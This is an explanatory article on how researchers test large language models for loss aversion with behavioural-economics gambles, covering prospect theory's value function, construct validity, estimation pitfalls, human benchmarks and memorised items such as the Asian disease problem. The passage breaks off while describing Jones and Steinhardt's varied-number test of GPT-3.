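# Measuring loss aversion in language models: the validity of behavioral-economics tasks

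## Loss aversion, construct validity and how a language model answers a test

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight in choice than a gain of the same size. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, often by offering them gambles, and researchers now offer the same gambles to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Suppose a researcher offers a model a fair coin toss that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The model declines, although the toss is worth $2.50 on average, and the researcher calls it loss averse.

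When a model turns down a gamble, loss aversion may be the reason, but the "no" could have other causes. The model may turn down nearly every gamble, including those that can't end in a loss. It may have seen the same question in its training text, next to a report that most people decline. The prompt may have asked it to answer as an ordinary person would, in which case the "no" is a prediction of what people would say. Its developer may have trained it to be careful around gambling, so that the "no" is closer to advice or to a refusal of the whole task. "No" may have been in the list position that the model tends to pick. The model may have got the arithmetic wrong. Or its answers may vary from call to call, and the next one would have been "yes".

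At least one language model has shown a general reluctance to gamble. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine assistant models a long series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, took the gamble on 31.9% of the trials in which the gamble had the higher expected value (the average payout, with each outcome weighted by its probability) and on 22.8% of those in which it had the lower. When that model refuses a gamble, the refusal is therefore very weak evidence of how it weighs losses. Marks and Vollberg point out that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. The difference could matter there, because an agent that shuns all risk would need a different correction from one that overweights losses.

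### The value function

The usual definition of loss aversion comes from prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people attach value to gains and losses rather than to the total wealth they end up with, and that value falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. The form in common use goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. With one exponent for both sides it reads:

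v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

Here x is the change in money from a reference point, normally what the respondent had before the choice, and v(x) is what that change is worth to the respondent. The exponent α sets how fast sensitivity fades as amounts grow. When α is below 1, the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. The expression (−x) turns the loss into a positive number so that the exponent can apply to it. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. The respondent weighs the two equally when λ = 1, is loss averse when λ is above 1, and is gain seeking when λ is below 1.

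Marks and Vollberg use the canonical human estimates, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, as a benchmark. With these values, the $15 gain in the coin toss is worth about 10.8 and the $10 loss about −17.1. Weighting each by its probability of one half (the full theory also adjusts probabilities) gives −3.1, so the respondent declines. With λ = 1 and the same α, the loss is worth only −7.6 and the weighted sum is +1.6, so the respondent accepts. The respondent switches from accepting to declining at λ ≈ 1.43.

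So a "no" puts λ above 1.43, if the value function produced the answer without error. A "yes" puts λ below 1.43, which still allows for mild loss aversion. One toss gives only one such bound, so researchers vary the amounts. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on thirty mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. The alternative to each gamble was a sure zero, and the possible loss ranged from a fifth of the possible gain to twice its size. An agent that considered only expected value would accept 65% of the gambles. A model that turns down a third of them has therefore shown no loss aversion, although the number of refusals alone might suggest it.

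Risk aversion, unlike loss aversion, means preferring a sure amount to a gamble of equal or higher expected value, whether or not losses are possible. If a respondent chooses between $5 for certain and a coin toss for $10 or nothing, no loss is possible, so λ drops out of the calculation. But α = 0.88 still makes the sure $5 more attractive (4.1 against 3.8). Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, attributed both people's caution over gains and their risk seeking when every outcome is a loss to this diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts. A test of loss aversion has to distinguish it from risk aversion.

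Researchers infer the ratio λ from choices, so a system can have a λ of 2.25 without feeling anything, even though the word "aversion" suggests a feeling.

### What would make the test valid

Nobody can observe a loss-aversion coefficient directly, which raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) followed several years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

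Cronbach and Meehl's worked example raises the same problem as the coin toss. Scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should be related to ambition. These results strengthen the anxiety interpretation by counting against ambition. When a model declines a coin toss, the alternative explanation might be a habit of declining gambles, and ruling that out would likewise require further results.

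This evidence takes several forms. A test has content validity if its items cover the full range of the attribute. For loss aversion, that means many stakes and many ratios of gain to loss, in other settings as well as gambling. A single coin toss for dollars covers only one combination of these. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later behaviour. For example, a model that scores λ = 2 should, when it later manages a purchasing budget, pass up deals whose possible gain only slightly exceeds the possible loss.

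Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added the two forms of validity most relevant to the gambles. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same attribute. A model that looks loss averse on coin tosses should also ask more to give up an object than it would pay to get it. Discriminant validity is separation from measures of different attributes, so λ should not just track how often the model declines gambles that cannot lose. Both are necessary because any test, in their account, combines a trait with a method, and the method itself affects the scores. They reprinted data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Courtesy as rated by peers correlated .74 with honesty as rated by peers, but only .13 with courtesy on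 the word-association test, so the ratings reflected the rating method more than courtesy. Accepting or rejecting coin tosses is also a method, and a model's λ may partly reflect that format.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, stresses that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, never of the test alone, so even if a scale works for people, researchers have to validate the interpretation of its scores again for a model. They first need to establish whether the model has any property that the score could measure. High reliability doesn't establish this, because a score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

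Validity is often poorly established in the wider field of model testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results for 16.0%. These percentages are approximate because the coding involved judgment, and two readings of the same papers agreed only moderately. Most benchmarks can at least be scored against correct answers, as with a sum or a piece of computer code, but a loss-aversion task measures a preference, which has no correct answer.

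### How a model takes a test

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. At the point where it answers the coin-toss question, the model might put 70% on "no" and 30% on "yes". A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so all of a hundred calls return "no". At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so about seventy of the hundred return "no". Two studies can therefore get different results from the same model because they used different temperatures.

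Researchers often treat each such call as a person. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, ran a hundred sessions of GPT-4o and of Qwen2.5, an open model, in each condition of their experiments, and counted every session as the analogue of one participant. Marks and Vollberg simulated thirty "LLM-participants" per model, each with its own fixed number that determined which gambles it saw and in what order. Lin objects to treating these as independent participants. Repeated calls may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but they share the same parameters and training, whereas people have different histories. A thousand calls can estimate the 70% to within about three points, but the estimate applies only to one model's answer to one wording, and another wording may yield 30%.

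Large numbers of calls also make tiny effects statistically significant. For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, Marks and Vollberg estimated loss-aversion coefficients between 1.005 and 1.04 across their conditions. All were statistically distinguishable from 1, the value at which losses and gains are weighted equally, but they represent almost no loss aversion.

Unlike a human participant, the model also carries no memory from one call to the next. A person remembers having just lost three tosses, but the model has no record of them unless the researcher pastes the earlier exchange into the prompt. Doing so changes the test, because the model tends to continue in agreement with its earlier answers, and Lin warns against mistaking that consistency for a trait. The model also has no real money at stake. People in psychology experiments often answer about imaginary sums too, but they have paid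 bills and know what it is to be $10 short. For the model, "$10" is a string of characters with associations from its training text.

Researchers then have to convert the answer into data, usually with another program. Mistakes at this step can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Marks and Vollberg audited their stored responses and found that Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, so a rule that took the last number in the reply recorded the wrong one.

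The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so if a researcher asks it about a coin toss, it may well continue with a second question. To test the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Marks and Vollberg wrote prompts that broke off mid-sentence, so that the natural continuation was an answer. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests and good replies, and learning from records of which of two answers a rater preferred. Reasoning models are further trained to write out their working before they reply, and their working on a coin toss can easily include the calculation that yields $2.50. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, another open model, on even-chance mixed gambles. These models may weigh gains and losses alike,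 or they may have mistaken the question for an exercise in expected value, a confusion that Lin gives as an example of a prompt not measuring what it was meant to measure.

### Three claims that studies run together

"The model is loss averse" can mean that the model's answers to a given study's prompts fit a λ above 1. This claim about output is fairly easy to establish. Yechiam and Tarabeih obtained a coefficient of 1.09 for GPT-4o on a short list of coin-toss lotteries with no other material in the prompt, which supports a claim about GPT-4o's answers to those lotteries.

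It can also mean that the model has a stable disposition to weigh losses more heavily. If so, the coefficient should hold when the researcher swaps the order of the options or changes the scenario from coin tosses to contracts, and the disposition should also appear in measures other than gambles. Collecting more answers to the original prompt doesn't test these predictions.

The most ambitious reading is that the model acquired the disposition from people, which could mean from text in which people recount their own choices, from textbooks and papers that describe loss aversion as a finding, or from the raters whose judgments guided post-training. Yechiam and Tarabeih favour an account in which models copy whatever behaviour they read about, which extends an older view that they sum up as "LLM see, LLM do". A stable asymmetry could equally come from a developer's policy on gambling advice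 rather than from human loss aversion. Comparing a model with people also requires an estimate of human loss aversion, and Yechiam and Tarabeih note that several recent studies dispute whether people are loss averse on average.

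## Estimating loss aversion from gambles, and what else gives the same answers

### From a list of answers to a coefficient

Researchers often estimate λ with a list of coin tosses in which the gain stays the same while the loss grows. In the list that Yechiam and Tarabeih gave to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, tails always wins $6, while heads loses $2 in the first lottery, $3 in the second and so on up to $7. A later experiment extended the losses to $10. The model accepts or rejects each lottery, and if it rejects, it neither wins nor loses anything.

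Suppose the model accepts a loss of $4 and rejects a loss of $5. If the value of money is linear (α = 1 in the value function), accepting the $4 loss means that 4λ is below 6, so λ is below 6/4 = 1.5. Rejecting the $5 loss means that 5λ is above 6, so λ is above 6/5 = 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint of the two bounds:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

Using the midpoint is a convention. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) instead divides the gain by the smallest rejected loss, which would give 1.2 for the same answers. With α = 0.88 instead of 1, the bounds become 1.17 and 1.43 and the midpoint 1.30. A model that scores 1.2 in one paper and 1.35 in another may therefore have given identical answers.

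The spacing of the list also matters. A respondent with λ = 1 accepts every loss up to $5, rejects $7, and has no preference at $6, where the toss is worth nothing on average. If it rejects that toss, the formula gives (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10, and if it accepts, 0.93. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe GPT-4o's coefficient of 1.09 as a very minor loss-aversion bias. It is also about what a perfectly neutral model would score by turning down the one even bet. (The 1.09 is a mean over a hundred sessions, so other mixtures of answers could produce it too.)

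The formula also assumes that the respondent switches only once. At a temperature above 0, a model may accept a loss of $3, reject $4 and then accept $5. Its smallest rejected loss is $4 and its largest accepted loss is $5, so the formula returns 1.35, the same as for the respondent who switched once. Zeif and Yechiam excluded people who gave such answers from their estimates.

A logistic model handles inconsistency better, because it treats every answer as a matter of probability:

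P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β(½G − ½λL)

G is the gain and L is the size of the loss. The expression in brackets is the toss's value to the respondent, where rejecting the toss has a value of zero. Choice consistency, β, sets how strongly that value affects the answer. With β near 0, the respondent accepts half the time regardless of the amounts, and with a very large β, it accepts any toss with a value even slightly above zero. For $15 against $10, λ = 2 and β = 0.4 give z = 0.4 × (7.5 − 10) = −1, so the respondent accepts 27% of the time. With λ = 1 and the same β, z is +1 and it accepts 73% of the time. A fitting program searches for the λ and β whose predicted probabilities come closest to the actual answers.

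At temperature 0, this search finds no finite best value for β. If a model always accepts the $4 loss and always rejects the $5 loss, any λ between 1.2 and 1.5 fits its answers, and the fit keeps improving as β grows, so the program raises β until it reaches the limit the researcher set. The logistic model then gives no more information about λ than the switching point did.

### A fixed leaning towards "reject"

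Now take a model that weighs gains and losses equally but tends to answer "reject" for some reason unrelated to the amounts, such as caution about gambling that it learned in post-training. In the logistic model this leaning is a constant, c, which lowers z by the same amount for every toss:

z = β(½G − ½λL) − c

Suppose a model has no loss aversion (λ = 1) but has a fixed leaning toward rejecting gambles (c = 1), with β = 0.4. It is undecided when 0.2(G − L) = 1, so the gain must exceed the loss by $5. When the possible loss is $10, the model is undecided at a gain of $15, and a researcher who leaves c out of the equation will conclude that λ is 1.5. When the possible loss is $100, it is undecided at $105, and the same researcher will conclude that λ is 1.05. If λ really were 1.5 and c were 0, it would be undecided at $150. Apparent loss aversion that fades as the stakes rise is therefore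 a sign of a fixed leaning.

To see this, the researcher has to vary the gain as well as the loss. On a list where every gain is $6, the term ½βG is the same for every item, so it merges with c. A mildly loss-averse model with λ = 1.33, β = 0.3 and c = 0 then has z = 0.9 − 0.2L, and so does a loss-neutral model with a slight tendency to decline, with λ = 1, β = 0.4 and c = 0.3. Both predict the same probability for every item, so collecting more answers to the list can't separate them. A leaning of 0.3 would lower a 50% acceptance rate only to 43%.

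A gamble without losses can also reveal the leaning. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, asked Israeli students to choose between 4 sheqels for certain and an even chance of 5 or 7. The gamble is better whatever happens, so they used it as an attention check and excluded anyone who took the 4. The neutral model with c = 1 would take the gamble only 45% of the time, since z = 0.4 × (6 − 4) − 1 = −0.2. A respondent with λ = 2, the same β and no leaning would take it 69% of the time.

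### General caution about risk

Risk aversion can imitate loss aversion more closely. Imagine a respondent that dislikes spread, whether or not any outcome is a loss. It values an even-chance gamble at the average outcome minus a third of the distance between the average and either outcome. For a toss that wins G or loses L, the average is ½(G − L) and the distance is ½(G + L), so the value is:

½(G − L) − ⅓ × ½(G + L) = ⅓G − ⅔L

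The loss has twice the weight of the gain, so on every 50/50 mixed gamble against zero, at any stakes, this respondent behaves exactly like one with λ = 2. We can't distinguish the two by varying the gain or by adding c to the equation.

Adding a constant to every outcome distinguishes loss aversion from a dislike of spread. Take the toss that wins $15 or loses $10, with $0 as the alternative. Adding $100 to each outcome makes the choice one between $100 for certain and an even chance of $115 or $90. If the reference point is still zero, none of these outcomes is a loss, so λ has no effect and the gamble is worth $102.50. A respondent with λ = 2 therefore accepts it, though it refused the original. A value function with α = 0.88 lowers the gamble's worth by only about nine cents. The respondent that dislikes spread deducts $4.17, which makes the gamble worth $102.50 − $4.17 = $98.33, so it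 refuses both times.

| Respondent | Gain it wants before it risks $10 | Gain it wants before it risks $100 | $100 for certain, or $115/$90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse, λ = 2 | $20 | $200 | takes the gamble |
| Neutral, with a fixed leaning towards "reject" (β = 0.4, c = 1) | $15 | $105 | undecided, as it was before the $100 |
| Dislikes spread | $20 | $200 | takes the sure $100 |

A refusal in the last column is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because the respondent may have taken the sure $100 as the reference point. Then $115 counts as a gain of $15 and $90 as a loss of $10, and a respondent with λ = 2 refuses for the same reason as before. A careless prompt could easily cause this in a language model, for instance by presenting the $100 as money the model already holds. So a switch from refusing to accepting is good evidence that the original refusal came from loss aversion,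 while two refusals could come from general caution or a shifted reference point.

People don't reliably switch to gambling when the possible loss is removed, either. Ert and Erev offered students a choice between 5 sheqels for certain and an even chance of winning 15 or losing 5. They also offered the same choice with 35 sheqels added to every outcome, which made it 40 for certain or an even chance of 50 or 30. Half of the students saw the amounts in sheqels (about $0.27 each) and half in agoras (100 to the sheqel). In agoras, 38% gambled when a loss was possible and 54% when it was not, as loss aversion predicts, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In sheqels the result reversed, with 51% gambling when a loss was possible and 31% when it was not.

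The reversal may have occurred because students expected the experimenters to cover their losses and so did not treat them as real. To test this, Ert and Erev paid 72 students for an unrelated task, so that the students would be losing their own money. The reversal remained, at 58% against 31%. Ert and Erev suggest that large numerals encourage people to ignore the amounts and look only at the chances of winning and losing. If the unit of currency can reverse the result in people, researchers should run the added-constant test on models in more than one unit.

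### A sure gain against a possible loss

In the gambles so far, the alternative to gambling was always zero. Some tests offer a sure gain instead, which makes risk aversion a factor again and the arithmetic easy to get wrong. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. Its loss-aversion test offers a choice between a sure amount a and a gamble with equal chances of winning a multiple of a and losing a. The paper writes the multiple as λ, but we write it as m because it describes the payoff and is not the loss-aversion coefficient.

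The gamble's expected value is ½ma − ½a = ½(m − 1)a, which exceeds the certain amount a only when m is above 3. Malberg and colleagues require only that m be above 2, and they state that the gamble then has the more profitable outcome in expectation. When m is between 2 and 3, a model that maximised expected value would take the certain amount, and the test would count that answer towards loss aversion. With a = $100 and m = 2.5, for example, the choice is between $100 for certain and a gamble worth $75 on average. Ert and Erev, whose version of an older problem Malberg and colleagues adapted, had used a choice of this form with m equal to 3 (5 sheqels against 15 or −5), which gives both options the same expected value.

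The scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model keeps preferring the sure amount when the two options swap places. The average was 0.33. WizardLM-2 8x22B scored 0.73, Qwen2.5 72B 0.69 and GPT-4o 0.62, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about zero. Wherever m was below 3, a model may have scored high by doing the sum correctly.

Raising m above 3 would correct the arithmetic, but a refusal still wouldn't be specific to loss aversion. A respondent with α = 0.88 and λ = 1 takes the sure amount until m reaches about 3.5, simply because large gains are worth proportionally less to it. With λ = 2.25, it takes the sure amount until m reaches about 5.2. Only multiples between those values distinguish the two respondents, and even there a general preference for certainty could produce a refusal. But if the alternative is zero, a respondent with λ = 1 accepts every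 50/50 toss whose gain exceeds its loss, for any α, provided it applies to both gains and losses.

### When the data cannot determine λ

The coefficient describes how a respondent trades losses against gains, so at least some of the choices have to involve both. Suppose every outcome is a loss. Option A loses $5,000 with a probability of 80%, and option B loses $3,500 for certain. With α = 1 and undistorted probabilities, A is worth −4,000λ and B is worth −3,500λ. The probability of choosing A then depends on:

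z = β(−4,000λ + 3,500λ) = −500βλ

z is −1 both when λ = 2 and β = 0.001 and when λ = 1 and β = 0.002. We can estimate the product of λ and β from the choices, but we can't distinguish a respondent that cares twice as much about losses from one that chooses twice as consistently.

This pair of options comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026). Ge and colleagues gave three such pairs to 20 models and 360 people, once with all outcomes as gains and once with all as losses. No gamble mixed gains and losses. They also point out the problem with λ and β. λ doesn't affect choices in the gain version, so those choices can determine β, and if β is the same for losses, dividing the product of λ and β by it gives λ. But this λ compares how decisively a respondent answers two separate sets of questions. A model that chose erratically between gains and decisively between losses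 would be classed as loss averse even though it had never weighed a loss against a gain.

The estimates are unstable. Ge and colleagues let each parameter range from 0.01 to 1,000, and the standard model estimated both λ and β at 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Taken literally, these estimates mean that both language models would refuse a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $1. But their answers probably varied so little that very large values of β and λ all fitted about equally well, and the program reached the upper limit. When Ge and colleagues presented the same gambles as lists of past payoffs, DeepSeek-R1's estimated λ was 1.20.

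For their main analysis, they replaced λ with two consistency parameters, one for gains and one for losses, and used the ratio of the second to the first as a proxy for loss aversion. The standard and alternative models gave opposite results for the human participants, even though both were fitted to the same choices and had the same average squared error, 0.004. Under the standard model, people had λ = 66, which is enormous loss aversion. Under the alternative, their consistency was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, a ratio of about 0.0001, which would mean almost total indifference to losses.

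Confidence intervals do little to reveal this. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ge and colleagues report a consistency of 815 for gains with a 95% interval from 951 to 951, so the interval has no width and doesn't contain the estimate. They sensibly advise readers to treat the parameters as a descriptive summary and to rely on broad comparisons between models, but this means the parameters can't show whether any of the models is loss averse.

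Even when the gambles are suitable, fitted parameters are meaningful only if the utility function describes the choices well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, criticise earlier studies for interpreting parameters without closely checking the fit. They fitted a wide range of utility functions to the lottery choices of six small open models, then used them to predict choices they had held back. The best function predicted 93.88% of these choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 60.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Guessing between two options would get about half right, so coefficients from a fit that poor describe very little of the model's behaviour. The prospect-theory value function, which contains λ, was tested but was not the best function for any of the six models.

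Wang and colleagues add that accuracy should not be expected to approach 100%, because the models choose probabilistically. High accuracy also doesn't show that λ measures loss aversion. Ge and colleagues' fit for GPT-5.1 with λ = 1,000 had a correlation of 1.00 with the model's actual choices. If a model rejects every mixed gamble on a list, a huge λ predicts all its answers, but so does a large fixed bias towards rejecting.

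### What people score

The classic human benchmark for λ is Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but three more recent estimates reported by Yechiam and Tarabeih differ from it and from one another. Brown and colleagues (2024) found a mean λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, while Walasek and colleagues (2024) found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalyzed only the lotteries in Brown and colleagues' data with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, and found 1.07, which did not differ significantly from 1. Yechiam is an author of both this lowest estimate and the study that reports all three. Zeif and Yechiam, who discuss earlier versions of the first two analyses, attribute the gap between them to differences in the studies selected, the tasks and the versions of prospect theory used.

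The range of losses in the list partly explains the result. One list from Mrkva and colleagues (2020), which Zeif and Yechiam examine, offers a gain of $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. The lower bound on a respondent's λ is 10, 4, 2 or 1, depending on which loss they first reject, or 0 if they reject none. People who chose among these five outcomes at random would average 3.4, so careless answers look like strong loss aversion. (Zeif and Yechiam give 3.47 because they enter 1.33 for someone who rejects only the last item, although $100 against $100 gives 1.) A similar error arises when people judge each loss by its rank in the list and so settle near the middle, or when they treat the list as a multiple-choice exam and accept only the lottery with the smallest loss.

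The same arithmetic applies to models. On Yechiam and Tarabeih's list up to $7, a program that switched from "accept" to "reject" at a random place would average a λ of 1.53. Their longer list is balanced, with four losses below the $6 gain and four above it, but the average would still be 1.22. The remaining bias comes from λ being a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who does the reverse. Their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, so the mean is 1.25 even though the two opposite weightings cancel out. The median is less affected by this, so a mean λ of 1.2 reported alone does not establish any asymmetry.

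Zeif and Yechiam tested the effect of the list directly. They gave 400 online participants the lotteries from Mrkva and colleagues, with a gain of $6 and losses from $2 to $7. The mean λ was 1.59 when the losses appeared in increasing order and 1.32 when they appeared in random order. A second study with 401 people used losses from $4 to $8, centered on the $6 gain and in random order, and the mean λ was 0.92.

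Estimates of loss aversion also depend on the stakes. Across five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 participants, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts, a mean λ of 1.16 when losses averaged $40, and 1.54 at around $100. In these studies λ rose with the stakes, whereas a fixed bias towards answering "reject" makes it fall. A model whose apparent λ falls as the amounts grow would therefore differ from these participants even if its average λ matched theirs.

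The way the gamble is offered also affects the estimate of λ. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) asked people whether they would play a gamble with a 50% chance to win $2,000 and a 50% chance to lose $500, and 45% said yes. In a 2008 study, Ert and Erev asked people to choose between the same gamble and $0 with certainty, and 78% chose the gamble. Assuming linear values, the first result puts the typical person's λ above 4 and the second puts it below 4. Ert and Erev attribute the difference to the status quo, because asking people whether they would play makes not playing the default in a way that listing both options does not.

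Those percentages come from two separate studies, so the participants may also have differed. In their own test, Ert and Erev gave the same students both versions, for real money. When asked whether they wanted to play a gamble to gain or lose 1,000 agoras (about $2.70), 32% said yes. When zero was listed as the other option, 49% chose the gamble. This gap is smaller than in the first comparison, and it disappeared when the same stake was written as 10 sheqels (53% and 52%). Many studies of models use an accept-or-reject format, so their results may partly reflect a preference for leaving things as they are.

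Averages also don't show how many people are not loss averse. Anyone who accepts an even chance of winning or losing the same amount appears to be loss tolerant, with a λ of 1 or less. In Zeif and Yechiam's second study, 50.7% accepted such a bet for $6. Participants accepted less often as the loss grew, so they were clearly paying attention to the amounts, although choosing at random would have produced about the same percentage. In the half of that study where people chose between the lottery and zero, the median λ was 0.86. At small stakes, a model that weighs gains and losses equally may be closer to the typical person than one with λ = 2.25.

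Defenders of loss aversion have answers to much of this criticism. Mrkva and colleagues argued that loss aversion is "alive and well" even for small amounts. According to Zeif and Yechiam, that team used a very large sample and found a mean λ above 1 in every one of its studies of risky choices, and above 2.25 in most of them. Participants with a higher λ also tended to ask more for an object they owned relative to what they would pay for it, which would be surprising if λ were only noise. Zeif and Yechiam found this correlation to be weak, but their own replication supports part of the defense. With the original items, only 22.8% of their participants accepted the even bet for $6 and only 6.8% accepted the one for $100. Random order made no significant difference to the $100 task, where the mean λ was 2.38.

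A defender can also reply that if people drift towards the middle of a list, a list centred on the even bet will pull their λ towards 1, whatever they think of losses. The 0.92 may therefore be as much a product of its list as the 1.59. Balanced lists also did not remove loss aversion at $100, where the mean was 1.54, still a sizeable asymmetry.

There is also a theoretical reply, based on an observation by the economist Matthew Rabin that Ert and Erev recount. If people turned down an even chance to win $11 or lose $10 only because extra wealth matters less and less to them, they would also have to turn down an even chance to win a billion dollars or lose $100, which nobody would. Something else must explain such refusals, and loss aversion is the obvious candidate. But the argument applies only to people who refuse small bets, and about half of the people given Zeif and Yechiam's balanced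 list did not.

On this evidence, the case for human loss aversion is fairly strong at stakes of $100 and weak at a few dollars, so the classic estimate of 2.25 is a poor benchmark for a model that has answered questions about $6. Suppose a model scored 1.3 on such a list, using Zeif and Yechiam's estimator. It would seem much less loss averse than people if compared with 2.25, about average compared with participants who saw the lopsided list in random order (1.32), and more loss averse than those who saw the balanced list (0.92). To tell which description is right, we would need answers from people who were given the same items in the same format.

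## Memorised problems: the Asian disease case

Famous test items have the most human answers for comparison, but a model has most likely read both the items and the answers. The standard example is the Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). A disease threatens to kill 600 people in the United States, and the country must choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read about lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read about deaths. Under A, 400 people would die for certain, while under B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose A.

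The two versions have identical consequences, so the 50-point gap is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as losses rather than gains. The problem can't show that a language model gives losses more weight than gains, even if the model's answers change in the same way.

### Why λ cancels

Put lives in place of dollars in the value function, with α = 0.88 and with the probabilities taken at face value. When the problem is about lives saved, the two programmes are worth:

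A: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

B: ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

A is worth more, so the respondent takes the sure option. When the problem is about deaths, every outcome is a loss and λ multiplies both sides:

A: −λ × 400^0.88 ≈ −195λ

B: −λ × ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −186λ

B is now the less bad option, whether λ is 2.25, 1 or 0.5. The choice changes because α is below 1 and because the wording moves the reference point from "nobody survives" to "nobody dies". With α = 1, the respondent would have no preference in either version. The full theory also distorts the probabilities, which would change the 93 and the 186 but still leave λ on both sides of the comparison. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman correctly describe the majority's preference for saving 200 people as risk averse.

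If people choose probabilistically, λ does affect how decisively they choose between two losses. The students were slightly more decisive about deaths (78% against 22%) than about lives saved (72% against 28%), even though the two options differ less in value for deaths when λ = 1. Assuming the same β in both versions, the percentages imply a λ of about 1.9. Like the estimates by Ge and colleagues, this value comes from comparing two separate sets of answers, here from different students, so it is weak evidence even though it looks typical of humans.

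Loss aversion could also affect the choice if respondents took the sure option, A, as their reference point. In both versions, B would then offer a one-third chance of 400 more survivors than A and a two-thirds chance of 200 fewer. With λ = 2.25, B is worth about 65 − 159 = −94, so they would reject it whether the text mentions survivors or deaths. A respondent can therefore be strongly loss averse and show no framing effect.

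### Three routes to the human answer

Even as a test of framing, the problem has a weakness when the respondent is a language model. It was published in 1981 and is usually reprinted with the percentages of people who chose each option and the conclusion that people avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. Researchers still repeat it in new papers. *CogBias* (2026), which introduces a new set of bias tests for language models, presents "200 saved" against "400 die" as the standard example of framing. Developers rarely publish their training text, but a model trained on a large part of the web has very likely seen this problem.

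A model could arrive at the human pattern by recall, having seen the problem so many times that "200 people will be saved" leads to A and "400 people will die" leads to B, much as "the capital of France is" leads to "Paris". It could also follow a script, having learned what framing studies generally find and producing that result whenever a task looks like a framing study, whatever the story. Or it could have a general disposition to treat gains and losses differently, which would also appear in tasks that don't resemble an experiment. The disposition is what would matter to a hospital that uses a model to compare treatments and reports its figures sometimes as survivors and sometimes as deaths.

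Giving a model the original problem can't distinguish these routes, because all three would produce the same answers. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard a well-known version about a hypothetical disease. Initially, every model preferred one programme when the text described people saved and the other when it described people dying. Talboy and Fuller interpret these switches as human-like susceptibility to wording. When they retested Bard about six months later, it gave consistent answers. Their prompt asked each model to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials", perhaps to stop it from looking up the answer. But a model can recall a problem from training without reference materials, because whatever it has retained is in its parameters.

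### GPT-3 and other numbers

Changing the numbers is a simple way to test for recall. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) did this with the davinci-002 version of GPT-3, which OpenAI has since superseded. They used eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000 and eleven probabilities of saving everyone, from one in six to five in six. They adjusted the number of people saved for certain so that the two options always had the same expected outcome. They also swapped the order of the options and the labels A and B, which brought the total to 704 prompts. Each prompt ended with "Answer: Option", so the model only had to supply the letter.

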